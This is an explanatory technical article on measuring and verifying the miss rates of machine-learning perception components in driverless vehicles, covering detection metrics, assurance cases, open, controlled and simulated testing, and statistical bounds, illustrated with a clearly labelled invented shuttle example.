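# Verifying the accuracy of a machine-learning perception component in open, controlled and simulated testing

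## What an accuracy figure claims about a perception component

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into statements about its surroundings. In a driverless vehicle, the data come from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a typical statement is "pedestrian, 20 m ahead". Most perception components are now neural networks, which engineers train on large sets of labelled examples. Engineers don't write the rule that such a network uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, so reviewers can't check it by reading it. Confidence in the component therefore has to rest largely on its accuracy as measured in ordinary traffic, staged physical trials or simulation.

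*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which software first cleans and resizes the camera image. An object detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each thing it finds and labels each box. The labelled boxes update a store of tracked objects, which holds each object's estimated position and heading, and a decision component uses that store to steer and brake. The detector can fail at either step. It may draw no box around a stop sign, or draw the box but label the sign "give way".

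### Scoring one image

To score a detector, a tester needs a record of what was really in the scene, called the ground truth. For camera images, this is usually a set of boxes that human annotators drew. The tester compares a predicted box with a true one by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. By convention, a prediction counts as correct if its IoU is at least about 0.5. This threshold is looser than it sounds. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, point out that a box 41% too wide and 41% too tall has an IoU of 0.5, and so does a box of the right size that is 18% off in both directions. IoU also does not directly show whether a pedestrian is on the kerb or in the lane.

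*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, sets out the usual matching procedure. The detector gives every box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the tester discards the boxes below a chosen threshold. Starting from the most confident box, the tester pairs each prediction with the true box that it overlaps most, provided that the IoU reaches 0.5. A paired prediction is a true positive (TP). A prediction without a partner, including a second box on a pedestrian who already has one, is a false positive (FP). True boxes still unpaired at the end are false negatives (FN), or misses. Three ratios follow:

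precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall

None of these measures uses true negatives because, as *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) explains, failing to detect an object that is not there has no significance, and nobody could count how often it happens. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, therefore cannot be used, since it includes true negatives. It would also be misleading when the target is rare. Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the target is present in 1% of cases, a classifier that always answers "no" is 99% accurate.

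Precision and recall do not reflect how dangerous a missed object is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) works through one scene from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector found five of the scene's nine objects, missed four and made no false detections, so precision is 5/5, or 100%, recall is 5/9, or 56%, and the miss rate is 44%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist, whom a collision would probably have killed. If all four had been parked cars in a side street, precision and recall would have been the same. The paper's own metric, which accounts for what the detector missed and how fast things were moving, gives the scene a score of zero.

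Benchmark tables mostly also report average precision. When a tester lowers the confidence threshold, the detector keeps more boxes, so recall rises and precision tends to fall. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted over the full range of thresholds. Averaging this over object classes gives mean average precision (mAP). This is a sensible way to rank detectors but a poor basis for a safety claim, because a vehicle on the road runs at one threshold. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that precision and recall at that threshold matter more than an average over thresholds the vehicle will never use.

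### From images to encounters

A camera delivers ten or more images a second, so one pedestrian beside the road appears in dozens of them. A per-image score counts each appearance separately. The pedestrian's safety depends on whether the component reports them in time during the encounter. An encounter is one occasion on which an object that must be detected comes into the relevant area. Missing the pedestrian in one image in the middle of an encounter usually does no harm, but missing them in forty consecutive images may be fatal.

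Safety requirements start from harm, so they are first set for encounters, such as a car approaching a stop sign. For a car that must obey stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and use the number of signs the car will pass to calculate a tolerable probability of missing any single sign. They then use frame rate and braking distance to derive a per-image requirement of correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign on the planned path is within 80 m.

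The passage between the two units depends on how misses cluster. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, treats a warning system for taxiing aircraft that must recognise no-entry signs. The safety target allows a failure to confirm a sign in 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection, so a failure takes seven or more misses. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, then

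P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed over k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the sum is about 5 in 100,000, comfortably inside the target, and it reaches the target at p ≈ 0.124. A detector that misses one image in ten would be good enough.

How often missed detections endanger a car depends on whether the misses are independent. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculate this risk for a lidar detector on a car approaching a stationary car. Their tracking software drops an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and five more frames without braking can cause a crash, so a dangerous approach needs at least 14 misses among at most 55 frames. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames, or at most 6.7% with an allowance for sampling error. If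 misses were independent, a 6.7% miss rate per frame would mean about one dangerous approach in 87,000. But Salay and colleagues concede that independence fails for an unusual-looking car, because a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case, where the 6.7% consists entirely of cars the detector never reports, the same miss rate would mean one dangerous approach in fifteen.

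The evidence leans towards misses being clustered. Bloomfield and colleagues examined results on MOT16, a benchmark for tracking pedestrians in video. One tracker missed 24% of all pedestrian appearances, and 22% of the people went untracked for more than four fifths of their time in view. Misses scattered at random would have left almost nobody untracked for so long. Trackers have improved since, but the pattern persists in newer work that counts encounters directly. *GateTrace* (He, Yu and Wong, 2026) counts how often pedestrians in crowded video crossed a virtual line and how often the tracking system reported the crossing for the right person, in the right direction, at the right time and place. Three trackers that shared one detector recovered 98–99% of crossings by clearly visible people, but 39–47% of crossings by people who were mostly hidden. A person behind a crowd stays hidden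 for many consecutive frames, so these misses are likely to cluster. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) warns that a system can do well on standard benchmarks even though its tracks break up just as two road users are settling who goes first.

A per-image score can support a per-encounter requirement only with evidence about how errors cluster, so it is generally safer to count encounters instead of images.

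### The four parts of an accuracy figure

No one can check the claim that "the detector is 98% accurate" without knowing the metric, the population of conditions, the source of ground truth and the version of the component.

The metric includes the unit of counting, the matching rule and any deadline for the report. The population of conditions can matter just as much. In the recordings on which He and colleagues developed their method, the tracker ByteTrack recovered 580 of 724 crossings, or 80%. It recovered 98% for the most visible people and 46% for the least visible, so a busier entrance would lower the overall figure without any change to the software. Selection rules in a benchmark have the same effect. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, examine the "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons dataset, on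 which researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors. It contains people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. One detector had a miss rate, averaged over nine threshold settings, of 8.7% on this subset and 32.6% on more heavily hidden people. The rules can also exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car.

Ground truth has errors of its own, and they need not fall evenly. He and colleagues took their reference crossings from annotated boxes that extend over hidden parts of the body, so they asked two people to check a sample against the video. Working separately, the two confirmed all 18 of the sampled crossings in the most visible group, but only 18 of the 34 in the least visible. The true answer was least certain exactly where the trackers missed most. (The misses were real enough: ByteTrack failed to report eight of those 18 confirmed low-visibility crossings.)

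An accuracy figure applies to one version of a perception component. That version includes the trained network, the confidence threshold, the image preprocessing and any logic that combines detections afterwards, since a change to any of these can make the component miss an object it would have detected before. Engineers may retrain the network often. Salay and colleagues observe that the test data and the structure of the safety argument can be reused after retraining, but the miss rates must be measured again.

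### Operating conditions, operational profile and generalisation

The operating conditions of a component are the places, weather, light, objects and speeds for which it is approved, known in the automotive literature as the operational design domain. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, three of ambient light, three of obstruction and three of damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, some of which a vehicle will meet daily and others perhaps never. The operational profile records how often each condition occurs in actual use.

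Without a profile, the probability that a detector fails has no definite value. Pai explains that a trained network is deterministic once it has stopped learning, so the same image always produces the same output, right or wrong. Chance enters only through which images arrive. The failure probability is therefore the total probability of the inputs on which the network is wrong, and it changes when the same network is moved to a different town.

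Rare conditions can account for much of the sum. In the stopped-car study, crowded scenes made up only 3.5% of the data but contributed nearly nine tenths of the estimated upper limit on dangerous sequences of misses. The detector's measured miss rate in crowded scenes was 4.5%, slightly lower than elsewhere, but with only 67 test frames, Salay and colleagues had to allow for a true rate as high as 11%.

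An accuracy figure comes from a finite set of past inputs, but the vehicle will meet new ones. The generalisation claim is that the accuracy shown in testing will hold for new inputs throughout the operating conditions. Testers cannot calculate the error on all future inputs exactly, but they can bound it statistically. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, Pai finds that 26,393 independent samples would keep the gap between measured and true error within 0.012, with a probability of at least 99.9%. Most of the difficulty is in meeting the two conditions for this bound. The samples must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and they must be independent of each other, whereas successive frames of one video are strongly dependent.

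### An invented example: the shuttle

Suppose an operator wants to run a driverless shuttle at up to 20 km/h on a fixed route, and the shuttle relies on a pedestrian detector. The numbers that follow are invented. The operator distinguishes four conditions: clear day (80% of encounters), rainy day (12%), lit night (6%) and unlit night (2%). The operator must show with 95% confidence that the detector's miss rate is at most 1% in each condition. This means that a detector whose true miss rate exceeds 1% in a condition must have at most a one in twenty chance of passing the test for that condition.

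A miss is a pedestrian whom the detector has not reported by the time the shuttle is 15 m away. The distance follows from a braking formula that Feifel and colleagues use to separate near pedestrians from distant ones:

distance = 2 m + 4 m + v² / (2μg) + v · t

Here 2 m is a margin, 4 m is the length from the rear axle to the front of the vehicle, v is the speed, μ is the friction of the road (set at 0.3, for a slippery surface), g is gravitational acceleration and t is a processing time of 0.4 seconds. With the last two terms rounded up to whole metres, the formula gives 22 m at 30 km/h and 15 m at 20 km/h. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van at 8 m is left out of the count, since no detector could have reported them at 15 m. The shuttle has to handle that danger through its speed past parked vehicles. The operator also needs a separate limit on false alarms, because a detector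 that reported pedestrians everywhere would never miss one but would keep the shuttle from moving.

The limit applies to each condition separately because an average can hide a bad one. Consider a detector with these true miss rates, over 10,000 encounters that follow the operational profile:

| Condition | Encounters | Miss rate | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 0.2% | 16 |
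| Rainy day | 1,200 | 0.5% | 6 |
| Lit night | 600 | 1.0% | 6 |
| Unlit night | 200 | 20.0% | 40 |
| All conditions | 10,000 | 0.68% | 68 |

Overall the detector is well under 1%. On unlit nights it misses one pedestrian in five.

### The assurance case

A table of results leaves out the reasons for relying on it. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, developers set out those reasons in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated context. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. Paterson and colleagues, whose AMLAS method guides developers through building a safety case for a machine-learning component, stress that the argument is valid only in its stated context.

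Bloomfield and colleagues use a notation with three elements. A claim is a statement about a property of the system, for example that version 3.1 of the shuttle's detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians on unlit nights. Evidence is the factual material, such as a log of scored encounters. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and for the shuttle it must include reasons to think the logged encounters are representative of future ones. The context specifies the route, the top speed and the 15 m deadline.

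They also ask developers to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or its support. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as an incident record in which the detector repeatedly missed people in dark coats on the unlit stretch of the route. An undercutting defeater weakens the support without showing that the claim is false. For example, every unlit-night encounter in the log might turn out to come from three dry evenings and the same two volunteers. Each entry could be correct and the detector might still meet its limit, but the log would be far weaker evidence of how the detector will perform on the strangers the shuttle meets in November.

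## How open, controlled and simulated testing differ

To collect encounters with pedestrians on unlit roads at night, the shuttle operator could run the detector on the route and wait for pedestrians, pay people to walk in front of the shuttle, or generate the images on a computer. The logs might look the same, with a time, a distance and a hit or miss on every line. To interpret a miss rate from such a log, a reader needs to know who decided what appeared in the scene, whether the sensor recorded a physical scene, and how the tester knows the ground truth.

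In open testing, the tester measures accuracy on real sensor data from conditions they do not set. Controlled testing also uses real sensors, but the tester sets the conditions of the physical scene. In simulated testing, a model of the scene and the sensor generates the data.

| | Open real-world | Controlled real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what appears in the scene? | Other road users, weather and chance | The tester, within physical limits | The tester, through the model |
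| Does the sensor receive signals from a physical scene? | Yes | Yes | No, a program computes the data |
| How does the tester know the ground truth? | By reconstructing it, from labels or better sensors | From the trial plan and measuring instruments | By reading it from the model |
| What does the figure estimate? | Average accuracy over actual exposure | Accuracy under the chosen conditions | Accuracy under the chosen conditions, given that the model is right |

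Test environments differ in how much control they give testers. Bloomfield and colleagues rank a test track below a virtual environment for control and repeatability, and note that unanticipated events can still occur on the track.

Regulators use a similar division. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules has adopted a framework that requires credible methods such as simulation, track testing and real-world trials. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the same three methods in its summary of the proposed global regulation, and UN News (2026) adds that virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. The definitions here depend on control instead of location, because a tester can stage a scene on a public street as well as on a track.

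### How the tester knows what was there

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses "ground truth" only for a perfect description of the world. It uses "reference data" for what testers have in practice, which is an approximation from a perception system better than the one under test. By these definitions, open and controlled testing both use reference data. A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian it draws, so it has an exact record, but only of the simulated street.

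The choice of reference data affects which misses a tester can count. People can label the detector's own camera images without extra equipment, but a pedestrian hidden from the camera will usually be absent from the labels and so from the count of misses. A drone can film pedestrians behind parked cars, but treetops block its view. Satellite positioning with correction signals can locate a person to within a few centimetres, but buildings and trees interfere with the signals, and the person must carry a receiver.

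The clocks must also agree. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels 1.1 m in 0.2 s, so a 0.2 s clock error could make a report at 15.5 m look like one at 14.4 m, which the operator would score as a miss.

### What each figure estimates

Let m(c) be the detector's miss rate in condition c, and w(c) the share of encounters that fall in that condition. Open testing estimates the weighted average

Σ w(c) · m(c), summed over all conditions.

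For the shuttle's hypothetical detector, this is the overall rate of 0.68%. That rate weights each condition by how often it occurred in the test period. The weights match the operational profile only if the test period resembles later use. A log from June, for example, would contain too few dark evenings.

Controlled testing estimates m(c) for the conditions the tester stages. If the operator staged equal numbers of encounters in all four conditions and pooled the results, the expected miss rate would be 5.4%, compared with 0.68% for the same detector on the open road. Both figures are correct. The first is higher because unlit nights make up 25% of the staged encounters but only 2% of actual use.

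Simulated testing estimates the miss rate in the simulator's version of a condition. Suppose the simulator draws unlit streets too bright, and the detector misses 3% of pedestrians there but 20% on real unlit streets. More simulated encounters would reduce the statistical error in the 3% estimate without bringing it closer to 20%.

### Internal and external validity

A result has internal validity if the tester has attributed it to its true cause, and external validity if it holds for other people, places and times. A result can have either kind of validity without the other.

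Suppose the open log shows more misses at night than by day. Darkness may be the cause, but people out at night may also wear darker coats or cross in different places. The operator could test this by sending one volunteer, in one coat, along one path with the street lamps on and then off. If enough repetitions showed a difference, the operator could attribute it to the lamps with some confidence. The trial wouldn't establish external validity, such as whether the difference would be as large for a child in a yellow raincoat.

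A simulator can change one setting, such as darkness, while holding everything else constant. Any resulting change in the component's accuracy within the simulation can then be attributed to that setting with very high confidence. Attributing the change to real darkness also assumes that the simulator renders darkness correctly.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed their study for both internal and external validity. They drove a small model car around an indoor track and ran matching tests in simulation, with the same road layout, obstacle positions and surroundings, so that they could attribute differences in driving to the method of testing. They then moved to a second room with a different track shape, floor colour and background, and narrower lane markings, to see whether their findings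 still held. This extends the external validity of the results to another room, but that room is still very different from a public street.

### Cases near the borders

Replaying recorded road footage offline counts as open real-world testing of the detector, because other road users decided what appeared and a real camera recorded it, however long ago. Hoss and colleagues treat replay as the normal form of perception test, since engineers can run many versions of the software on one recording and only the sensors and their mounting stay fixed. If the tester selects particular clips, the average result no longer reflects how often conditions occur on the road and describes only the chosen conditions. Replay also makes it easy to test a network on footage it learned from. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires that test data not overlap with the learning data,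 however the tester runs the model.

A test in which a volunteer walks through a public street on the tester's instructions is harder to classify as open or controlled. The tester controls the volunteer's path and clothing but not the passers-by, the traffic or the weather. It helps to count each encounter separately, treating the volunteer's encounters as controlled and those of the passers-by as open. Including the volunteer in the open average would weight a staged event the same as a natural one. The instruments can also interfere with the test. Hoss and colleagues point out that a positioning backpack changes how the wearer looks to the sensors.

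Testing in a fog chamber is controlled real testing because the artificial fog consists of water droplets that scatter light before it reaches the sensor. How closely this fog resembles natural fog is a question of external validity. The laboratory test of the model car was also controlled real testing because the car's camera received light from physical obstacles. Four infrared cameras tracked reflective markers on the car and the obstacles 100 times a second, so the laboratory offered tight control and very good reference data. But success around a 4 m track is weak evidence of how a full-size vehicle would perform in traffic.

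Some inputs are partly real and partly computed. A workable rule is to label the test by the part the claim depends on. For example, if a tester adds synthetic fog to real photographs of pedestrians, the test is simulated for the claim "this detector finds pedestrians in fog", because that claim depends on the computed fog.

The rule also covers a virtual obstacle in a live camera feed. In the "mixed reality" tests of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulator drew only the obstacle, and software laid it over the live image with a transparency mask. For the depth sensor, the software compared the real and virtual distances at each pixel and kept the shorter. A claim about detecting that obstacle rests on simulated evidence, although a false alarm caused by the real background would still be a real observation.

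Bloomfield and colleagues mention testing real hardware in a room full of monitors. Such a test is simulated because the light reaching the camera, though physical, comes from a picture of a street. This is why the second question is about signals from a physical *scene*.

Neural rendering produces the simulated images that look closest to reality. A neural network learns a street's appearance from driving logs and can then generate views that no camera recorded. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) class these images as synthetic, even though the network learned from real measurements. An unchanged replay of a log is therefore real data, but it becomes a simulation if the street is rendered from half a metre to the left.

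### Classifying an experiment part by part

The 2026 paper is a mapping study, a survey that sorts a research literature into categories. It covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real tests of automated driving. Its authors found that they could not label whole experiments "real" or "simulated", so they divided each one into six components:

- scenario: the road and the environmental conditions, such as weather
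- actors: other road users and how they behave
- perception: the sensing and the observations it delivers
- localization: the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state
- actuation: steering, braking, throttle and the vehicle's motion
- control: the computer and the driving software

Each component then receives one of seven levels.

| Level | What supplies the component | Example |
|---|---|---|
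| Real | Entirely real content, live or recorded | Footage from the shuttle's route |
| Simulated | A general-purpose simulator or physics model | A pedestrian in a driving simulator |
| Pseudo-real | A standalone model built from real observations | A street rebuilt from driving logs |
| Pseudo-sim | A standalone model not built from real observations | Fog computed from optical equations alone |
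| Mixed | Real and simulated elements in one run | A virtual child in a live camera feed |
| Both | Separate real and simulated runs | A crossing staged on a track and repeated in a simulator |
| Not modelled | Nothing, as the component is absent | Steering, in a test of the detector alone |

The levels describe how an experiment supplies a component, not how closely the component matches reality. A general-purpose simulator is still "simulated" after engineers tune it with real data, whereas a standalone model fitted to similar data is "pseudo-real". The standalone model may be no more accurate than the simulator.

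The definitions apply to the border cases roughly as follows. The first four tests score only a detector, and the last involves a moving car.

| Test | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization, actuation and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed road footage | Real | Real | Real | Not modelled |
| Fog chamber, fixed camera | Real | Real | Real | Not modelled |
| Real images, synthetic fog | Mixed | Real | Mixed | Not modelled |
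| Street rebuilt by neural rendering | Pseudo-real | Pseudo-real | Pseudo-real | Not modelled |
| Virtual obstacle in a live feed | Real | Simulated | Mixed | Real |

Replayed footage and the fog chamber get the same level, although the footage is open testing and the chamber is controlled testing. The levels separate real from simulated content but do not show who chose it. Lambertenghi and colleagues record the origin of the test cases separately, and readers also need that information to interpret an accuracy figure.

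Few of the 235 experiments fit a single label. With components grouped into scene, sensing and control, 48 studies used simulated content in all three groups and only three used real content in all three. Across all 1,410 component ratings, 17.7% were pseudo-real, mixed or both. These counts depend on judgement. Three reviewers independently coded ten pilot studies with an agreement score of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they did not repeat this for the whole collection.

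In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical vehicle drives while a simulator supplies some or all of its surroundings. In the model-car experiments that used this arrangement, the car moved over a real floor, but the driving software received only the simulator's images. Calling this a test with a real vehicle would be accurate, but it could hide the fact that the detector was tested in simulation, because no light from a physical obstacle contributed to the images.

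The shuttle operator could mix all three settings in a single evening. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shuttle drives the unlit stretch and its detector misses four of 40 staged crossings by a volunteer, one of 25 passers-by, and one of 60 virtual children that software inserts into the camera feed. The miss rates are 10%, 4% and 1.7% respectively. A summary of "125 encounters in a real vehicle, 4.8% missed" would be arithmetically correct, but the pooled rate would fall if the operator only inserted more virtual children.

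## What accuracy in open real-world use supports

In open testing, nobody has to list the relevant conditions in advance. If the shuttle operator scores encounters as they occur in ordinary service, a person carrying a mattress or a child in a dinosaur costume will appear in the log about as often as the shuttle meets one. The share of pedestrians missed then directly estimates the miss rate in use, without a model of the street or a table of weights.

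This holds only if the log is a sample from the operational profile, so that every encounter in normal use has the same chance of entering the log. The operator could record all trips on the normal timetable, pick some at random and have annotators label every encounter on those trips. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such testing from debug testing, which aims to find as many failures as possible.

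Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, added deliberately difficult images to the test sets of a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector, which lowered measured performance as they had intended. The lower scores help engineers find weaknesses, but they don't estimate how often the component fails in ordinary use.

### From a clean record to an upper bound

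Suppose the detector misses nobody in n encounters. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector with a miss rate above the bound would get through n independent encounters without a miss less than one time in twenty. The bound is just over 1% at n = 298 and just under 1% at n = 299, so the operator needs 299 independent encounters without a miss to support the 1% limit. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

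One hundred encounters are too few to test reliably for a miss rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate has a 37% chance of getting through them without a miss. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves more generally that, with only 1/p samples, no deterministic procedure can reliably distinguish a system that fails with probability p from one that never fails.

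A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-encounter test only 22% of the time. A longer test can allow some misses. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more misses than the tester saw is 5%. By that rule, 473 encounters with one miss also support the 1% limit. The operator has to choose the number of encounters and the number of misses allowed before starting, because extending a failed test until it passes would give a bad detector extra chances.

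### Accident rates and the mileage argument

The same formula shows how much driving it takes to compare a fleet with human drivers by counting accidents. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016) made the mileage argument widely known. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces its results, which include 3.9 million miles for the corresponding test on reported injuries. To show a death rate 20% below the human one, a fleet would need 11 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 275 million miles in about 12.5 years and 11 billion in about 500.

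One company has since driven distances of this order. Waymo (2026) reports more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. That is enough mileage to assess injuries, but it is still short of the 275 million miles needed for deaths, a figure that assumes no fatal crashes. With one fatal crash, the requirement rises to about 435 million. Waymo also drove these miles after removing the human driver, so they could not have supported the decision to do so.

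Prior evidence can reduce the mileage required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* gives a figure of 69 million miles without a death for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicles are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The 2020 paper suggests that this confidence might come from simple backup safety systems that are easier to verify, but the assessor still has to justify it.

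Crash counts are also a poor measure of perception. Similarly, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that records of disengagements, in which a test vehicle hands control back to a human driver, probably understate sensor failures, because the records may omit failures that another part of the vehicle corrected or that nobody noticed.

Measuring perception directly requires labelled images. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate the cost of labelling enough of them if the target is still a rate of fatal accidents. They start from one death per 250 million km of driving in Germany and assume one labelled image every 10 m, which gives 25 billion images. They multiply this by 3 for statistical confidence, by 10 because people will expect machines to be safer than human drivers, and by 2 because perception should account for at most half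 of the acceptable risk. Labelling the resulting 1.5 trillion images at about €0.78 each would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019. They acknowledge that several of the factors are guesses, but this is the cheapest case they consider.

### Why a limit on misses is easier to test

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, show how to turn an accident target into a limit per event. For driving at 30 km/h on urban roads, they assume that a pedestrian appears on the road once in 100 hours, and they allow a collision with an impact speed of 10–20 km/h once in a million hours. So at most one appearance in 10,000 may end in such a collision.

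Dividing the accident target by the event rate does not by itself reduce the driving needed. To support a limit of one collision in 10,000 events, a tester needs about 30,000 events without a collision. At one event per 100 hours, that takes 3 million hours, the same as testing the accident target directly. Testing for misses instead of collisions reduces the driving. Most misses do not end in a collision, since the pedestrian may stay on the kerb or the detector may recover in time to brake, so the limit on misses can be looser. Pedestrians whom the detector should report are also far more common than pedestrians who step in front of the vehicle. If the shuttle meets 40 on each trip, it will meet 299 within eight trips.

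In return, the operator would also have to explain in the shuttle's safety case why a 1% miss rate at 15 m is low enough. Krook and colleagues point out that when developers divide a system requirement among components, meeting the component requirements must guarantee that the system meets its requirement throughout the operating conditions.

Redundancy can further reduce the testing needed, but the reduction depends on how correlated the detectors' errors are. If two detectors each missed 1% of pedestrians independently, and either could trigger the brakes, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 encounters. The operator could then test each detector against a limit of about 1%. Gottschalk and colleagues tested for independence by training networks on standard collections of small images. Even for the most dissimilar networks, the correlation between errors was close to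 0.60. At that correlation, two 1% detectors would both miss about 0.6% of pedestrians, sixty times the figure for independent ones. The correlation may be different for street scenes, but an operator who relies on independence has to measure it.

### Two thousand encounters on the shuttle's route

Suppose the operator scores 2,000 encounters in ordinary service and finds five misses. These numbers are invented, and the bounds assume for now that the encounters are independent.

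| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1,600 | 3 | 0.19% | 0.48% |
| Rainy day | 240 | 1 | 0.42% | 2.0% |
| Lit night | 120 | 1 | 0.83% | 3.9% |
| Unlit night | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7.2% |
| All conditions | 2,000 | 5 | 0.25% | 0.53% |

The overall bound of 0.53% is below 1%, but the operator's limit applies to each condition, and only clear days meet it. Unlit nights have the best observed rate, with none of 40 pedestrians missed, but the evidence for them is the weakest. A detector that missed one pedestrian in twenty on unlit nights would still have a 13% chance of producing that result.

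More open testing would eventually collect enough encounters on unlit nights, but slowly. They make up 2% of all encounters, so collecting 299 of them would mean logging about 15,000 in total. The operator could instead stage the missing ones on a track, although track results can differ from road results.

### Clustered encounters

The 2,000 encounters came from 50 trips of 40. Encounters on one trip share the same weather, the same sun angle and the same smear on the lens, so their results are likely to be related. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, the number of independent encounters that would carry the same information:

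effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of encounters, m is the number per trip, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two encounters on the same trip. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, so 2,000 encounters give about as much information as 678 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 matters because misses are rare. In this example, once the detector has missed one pedestrian on a trip, its chance of missing any other given pedestrian on that trip is about 5%, compared with 0.25% in general. With 678 effective encounters and the same observed rate, the upper bound on the overall miss rate rises from 0.53% to about 0.86%.

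Correlation between encounters on the same trip weakens the bounds for rare conditions most. If all 40 unlit-night encounters came from one trip, they would count as about 14 independent ones, and the bound for unlit nights would rise from 7.2% to roughly 20%. Driving longer that night would hardly help, because at this correlation a single trip can never count as more than 20 independent encounters. The operator should therefore spread testing over many nights.

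The operator also has to estimate the correlation, and five misses are too few to do that well. Repeating the calculation with a higher correlation would be prudent.

### Pedestrians whom nobody recorded

Suppose ten pedestrians in dark coats were so hard to see in the shuttle's camera images that both the annotators and the detector missed them. Their encounters would be absent from the log. Adding them gives 15 misses in 2,010 encounters and raises the miss rate from 0.25% to about 0.75%. The upper bound becomes about 1.15% if the encounters are independent and roughly 1.6% with the correction for clustering, so even the overall figure changes from a pass to a fail.

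Annotation errors do harm mainly when the detector misses the same pedestrians, such as someone in a dark coat against a dark hedge. If the annotators had overlooked 20 pedestrians for reasons unrelated to the detector's weaknesses, the detector would probably have found all 20. Reviewing disagreements between the detector and the labels can reveal pedestrians whom only the annotators overlooked, because they appear as false alarms, but not those whom both missed. The operator could use a thermal camera on a sample of trips and count the people who appear in its images but not in the labels.

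### Selected routes and unusable images

A tester who does not control the conditions still chooses where and when to drive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* warns that a developer could accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads. Counting encounters with pedestrians instead of miles prevents this, because an empty road has none, but a developer can still favour streets where pedestrians are easy to see.

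In the benchmarks that Waymo publishes, human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved most of its driving from one city to the other could therefore appear much safer or more dangerous when compared with a single national average. Waymo weights its benchmarks by where its cars drive, but its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for time of day in the same way. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has significant snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that were mapped beforehand. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the operating conditions match.

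Perception accuracy can also vary with location. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a traffic-light detector whose average precision was 0.85 on German test images but 0.51 on American and 0.55 on Brazilian ones, although its training data included all three countries. The shuttle's log could have a gap if, for example, service is cancelled in heavy rain. Reweighting by condition can correct a log that contains too little rain, but it cannot estimate the miss rate in weather when the shuttle never ran.

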